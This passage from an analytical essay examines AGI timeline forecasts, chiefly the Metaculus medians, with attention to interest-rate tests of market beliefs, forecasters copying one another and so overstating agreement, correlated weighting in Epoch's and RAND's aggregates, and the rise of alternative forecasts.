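| Ajeya Cotra | 60% | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy | 44% | 0.12 |
| Combined | 57% | |

Epoch AI combined these forecasts by taking a weighted average of the logarithms of their odds. Metaculus had nearly a quarter of the weight, but leaving it out and scaling up the other weights only lowers the combined figure from 57% to about 55%, because the other forecasts mostly agreed with Metaculus.

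*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), a better-known piece of economics, doesn't belong on this list. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect the available information.) It argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, and the probabilities in its growth model came from Cotra's forecast. A longer version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, November 2023), has a section on forecasts that covers Cotra, surveys of researchers and economists, and a growth model by Tom Davidson, but not Metaculus.

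Their argument does offer a test of whether investors act on early dates. It rests on a standard formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation):

r = ρ + σg

Here ρ is how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it, g is expected economic growth, and σ is how strongly people prefer to keep their spending even over time. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract money. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%.

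The American 30-year real interest rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. The Metaculus median for general AI was around 2040 that autumn, well within those 30 years. The market does not appear to have acted on the forecast. Either investors did not believe dates like that, or they did not think a system able to pass four tests would cause explosive economic growth, and both positions are reasonable.

The same year also shows that matching trends can mislead. According to Chow and colleagues, the 30-year real rate was still below zero in March 2022. Between March and July, the general median moved 18 years earlier. Central banks were raising interest rates that year to fight inflation, but a chart of the real rate and the median would look as if investors were starting to take AGI into account.

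### Counting one forecast several times

Forecasters read each other's work. On 6 December 2026, the key factors Metaculus listed for its general question included a 10 November post by the AI Futures Project, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The same list included "The Act of forecasting changes the forecast itself".

The general median moved seven months earlier around the time of the post, from November 2030 in the capture dated October to April 2030 on 6 December. This shift is consistent with the post influencing forecasters, but other AI news from the same weeks could also explain it. A key factor shows only that some users thought the post mattered.

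Metaculus forecasts in turn reach people on other sites. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a play-money market on when AI will pass a demanding Turing test, borrows testing criteria from Metaculus. Its description quotes a Metaculus median of July 2028, which comes from a separate question about a Turing test, not from either AGI question. Traders can therefore read a Metaculus forecast before they bet. Manifold uses the market for the large clock on its AI page, where the market's forecast appears as Manifold's own view.

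*Forecasting AGI*, an Alignment Forum post that attempts to cover every relevant Metaculus question and prediction market, says that one forecast "approximately matches Manifold's predictions". This agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the forecasters worked independently.

Averaging forecasts can mislead when one has influenced another. Suppose that Metaculus users would independently settle on 2030 and Manifold traders on 2036, giving an average of 2033. If the traders look at Metaculus first and move halfway towards it, to 2033, the average becomes mid-2031, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. If a reader also counts a website that merely repeats the Metaculus date, the average becomes 2031.

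If both groups look at each other's forecasts, the error is harder to see. Suppose each settles halfway between its own view and the date the other publishes. Metaculus ends up at 2032 and Manifold at 2034. The average is still 2033, so the copying has not biased it, but the gap has shrunk from six years to two. A reader who judges the uncertainty by how far the sources disagree will be much too confident.

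One trader on Manifold noticed such a narrowing, writing that there used to be a large gap between the two sites on AGI but that both now showed 2030, "with different definitions though". The dates alone can't show whether the traders and forecasters reached 2030 separately or by reading each other's forecasts.

The problem also affects more careful collections. Epoch AI describes Samotsvety as a team selected for strong performance on Metaculus and in forecasting contests, so Epoch's two most trusted forecasts, Samotsvety's and Metaculus's, come from overlapping groups of forecasters. Together they carry 63% of the weight. If all five forecasts in Epoch's set had independent errors of similar size, the set would be worth about 3.8 equally weighted forecasts (one divided by the sum of the squared weights). If Metaculus and Samotsvety shared all their errors, it would be worth about 2.2. The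 combined date would hardly change, but it would deserve much less confidence.

RAND's report has a similar weakness. Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier AGI dates as a signal of "high" robustness, and say their ratings reflect consistency and independence. Their sources for the shift are a survey of AI researchers, the Metaculus forecasts, and the 80,000 Hours review, which is largely a summary of surveys and forecasts, including Metaculus. They should have given the shift a lower rating, because they warn elsewhere that forecasting communities and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

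### Did AI progress move everyone at once?

Metaculus users, journalists and politicians all watch the same AI companies. If a new model impresses all three groups, their expected dates for AGI can move together without any group influencing the others.

The best evidence on whether the dates changed beliefs comes from surveys of AI researchers. Their median date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The Metaculus general median moved about nine years earlier, from 2040 to October 2031, between July 2022 and mid-2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that period, and researchers who work with these systems had little need for Metaculus to notice that something had changed.

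Some forecasters also explain changes to their timelines without relying on crowd forecasts. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 170 days. On that trend, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. The calculation uses measurements of AI models and doesn't need a Metaculus date.

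But new models don't necessarily move the medians. RAND notes that four leading AI companies released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025. The general median moved two months earlier, from June 2033 at the end of October to April 2033 in late February. Over roughly the same period, the weak median moved slightly later. Forecasters who already expected impressive models had no reason to change their dates when the models arrived, so if there is a common cause, it must be progress that surprises people.

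AI made surprisingly fast progress in 2026. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September. Metaculus's median date for general AI moved from February 2033 in June to November 2030 in the capture dated October, about when a surprise of this size should have affected it.

The year 2025 is a better test of whether the medians influence what other people say, because the general median reversed direction, moving from April 2030 in February to July 2033 in June. If journalists, campaigners and witnesses had been following it, they should have spoken with less urgency. Yet Yampolskiy told a UK committee that December that prediction markets pointed to 2027–2030, and writers kept quoting the long fall since 2020. They were not following the current median, though they may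 have been repeating an old one, which would still be a kind of influence.

Statements by company leaders are a simpler explanation for much of the political talk. Khanna got his date from Elon Musk, and Roose based his column on interviews with people inside the industry, so both could have heard that AGI might be close without Metaculus.

The medians could still have influenced people who follow them closely. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* shows that the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them moved earlier again in 2026. The Metaculus general median moved in much the same way. The project's forecasters and those on Metaculus could have been reacting to the same evidence or to each other, and finding out would require dated explanations from many individual forecasters.

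### Are other forecasts taking over?

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd's review for 80,000 Hours treated Metaculus as one of five groups worth consulting. For his October 2026 comparison, Todd advertised forecasts from superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself, but not Metaculus. The omission must be partly because he was scoring forecasts against what had happened, and nobody can score an AGI date until the question resolves.

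Todd's results still give readers some reason to look elsewhere. He found that a forecaster would have done well by taking what company leaders expected in six months and assuming it would take six to 18 months. He also counts *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress, among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the pace it described. The superforecasters did poorly, which weakens the usual argument for trusting forecasters on AI, that they have predicted other things well. But a forecaster who was right about revenue and benchmarks for 18 months could still be wrong about AGI, so these results give little reason to trust even the most accurate forecasters' AGI dates.

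Alexander's more basic complaint is that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". That is unfair about anyone's motives, but the frustration is understandable when people want to know when AI will take over office work and get a date that depends on a model Ferrari. An AI forecaster could answer the question they care about.

But AI forecasters are not yet a good replacement when the question is about AGI. Alexander calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly" because top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. He reports that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one in September, according to Todd.

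Expert panels have had more success in the press. In April 2026, Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) reported on a survey of tech workers, economists and professional forecasters about how AI would affect growth and jobs, which is closer to what most readers want to know than a date for AGI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement about the economic effects came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how fast people expected AI to improve, so even a perfectly accurate AGI date would leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

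Specialists can increasingly follow forecasts by named individuals as well as combined ones. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* favors individual forecasts because one person's revision is a real change of mind, while a combined forecast can hide who changed theirs.

Writers still quote the medians, however. 80,000 Hours updated its Metaculus figures in February 2026, and RAND used them in April. Unlike the alternatives, a Metaculus date is free, always current and short enough to fit in half a sentence. The most likely change is that writers now rely on it alone less often and quote it alongside other forecasts instead. A count of citations by year could test that, but nobody seems to have published one.
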